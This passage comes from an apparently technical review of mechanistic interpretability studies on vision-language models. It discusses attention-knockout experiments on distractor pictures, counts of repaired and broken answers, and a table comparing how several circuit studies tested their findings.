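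All these analyses exclude the pictures on which a model got either question wrong, which for Qwen-VL 3B is more than four fifths of them. The study therefore explains only how the override works when it succeeds. To explain why the model usually fails to override the picture, researchers would have to check whether the same heads are inactive in those cases, or active but too weak.

### Errors repaired and answers broken

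Huynh and colleagues study errors directly and cut the same kind of edge as the video experiment. They took 9,052 multiple-choice questions about single pictures and added as many as five irrelevant pictures, or distractors, to each. They rotated the options so that the right answer appeared once in each position, and counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right answer every time. Random guessing would have a 1 in 256 chance of getting a four-option question right under this rule.

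With five distractor pictures, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 70.7% to 51.4%. The model could find the right picture in 82% to 99% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so finding it wasn't the main problem. Telling the model which picture to use recovered only 18% of the loss on a more lenient accuracy measure. On that same measure, real distractors lowered accuracy by 13.1 points and black pictures by 2.4, so most of the harm came from the distractors' content.

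Huynh and colleagues used attention knockout in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28 to find the route this content takes. They counted the effects separately for 2,323 questions that the model had answered correctly without distractors but wrongly with five, and for 4,118 that it had answered correctly in both conditions. The last column is an estimate from the rounded percentages.

| Attention blocked | Errors repaired | Correct answers broken | Net change in correct answers |
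|---|---|---|---|
| From all other tokens to the distractors | 56% | 5% | about +1,100 |
| From the text after the pictures to the distractors | 47% | 5% | about +900 |
| From the last position to the distractors | 3% | 2% | about −10 |
| From every picture to everything before it | 10% | 57% | about −2,100 |

Blocking the text's attention to the distractors repaired nearly half of the errors and did little damage. Blocking it only from the last position barely helped, so the harmful information must have arrived through other text tokens. A researcher who cut only the direct edges could have concluded that the distractors had no influence on the answer. This is the relay problem with premise 1, that cutting an edge removes the corresponding information route.

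The result for the last position also illustrates the problem with premise 2. The cut corrects roughly 70 answers and breaks roughly 80 others, so the total number correct hardly changes, and accuracy alone would not show these roughly 150 differences.

Counting both repaired and broken answers also helps avoid reading too much into the repairs. The researchers selected the first group of questions because the model had got them wrong, so almost any disturbance will correct some of them. On BLINK, one of the five benchmarks, the mask in the last row would have looked successful if only repairs were counted, because it repaired 53% of the errors, but it also broke 46% of the correct answers.

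Das and colleagues proposed that mask to stop pictures from influencing one another. It also stops every picture from attending to the opening marker, a common attention sink, which could account for much of the damage. Its poor overall result therefore may not mean that influence between pictures is unimportant. The first two rows offer a more informative comparison, in which the wider cut also stops the distractors from influencing the relevant picture and repairs another 9% of the errors.

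The effect also depended on which layers were blocked. Blocking the text's attention to the distractors in layers 0 to 8 repaired 19% of the errors, compared with 47% for layers 9 to 17 and 7% for layers 18 to 27. Blocking it in every layer repaired 57%. The video experiment's random control lacked this kind of comparison between layers.

Huynh and colleagues then trained the model to give the same answers with and without distractors. Accuracy with five distractors rose from 51.4% to 67.0%, and attention from the question's words to the distractors fell in the middle layers, although the training objective didn't include attention. Training on the same pictures without the consistency requirement raised accuracy to 64.1% and shifted attention in a similar way. The shift in attention is consistent with the knockout results but doesn't prove that the new attention pattern caused the improvement.

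The knockouts show more about the intact model than pruning with preserved accuracy does, although they covered only one model and require someone to know which pictures are irrelevant. If blocking a set of edges reliably corrects particular wrong answers and leaves most right answers unchanged, the model was very probably using those edges when it made the errors.

### Comparing the tests

The table sets these studies beside the video experiment. A dash means that the study didn't run that kind of test.

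| Study | Unit | Sufficiency | Necessity | Errors | Alternative subgraphs | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (video) | Attention edges | Accuracy after pruning | Knockouts | — | Random cuts only | Other tasks and benchmarks |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Heads and neurons at each position | F above 0.8 | — | — | Parts swapped between circuits | Text parts used on images, and the reverse |
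| Żukowska and colleagues | Component edges | Accuracy on one class | Steering | Attack errors corrected | 20 searches per class | Weapon circuits used on captions |
| Lietzow and colleagues | Heads and MLPs at the last position | Single units copied between runs | Zero ablation | — | — | Conflicts other than colour |
| Huynh and colleagues | Attention edges | — | Knockouts | Repaired and broken answers | — | Five benchmarks |

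The errors column contains less evidence than it appears to. The first three studies ran a retained subgraph by itself, but none reported error agreement, the share of the full model's wrong answers that the subgraph reproduces. Huynh and colleagues examined errors closely, but only in the full model with a few edges blocked.

The column for alternative subgraphs lists no test on attention edges, because neither study that cut them looked for a different set that would have worked as well. Nikankin and colleagues swapped heads and neurons, and Żukowska and colleagues repeated a search over component edges.
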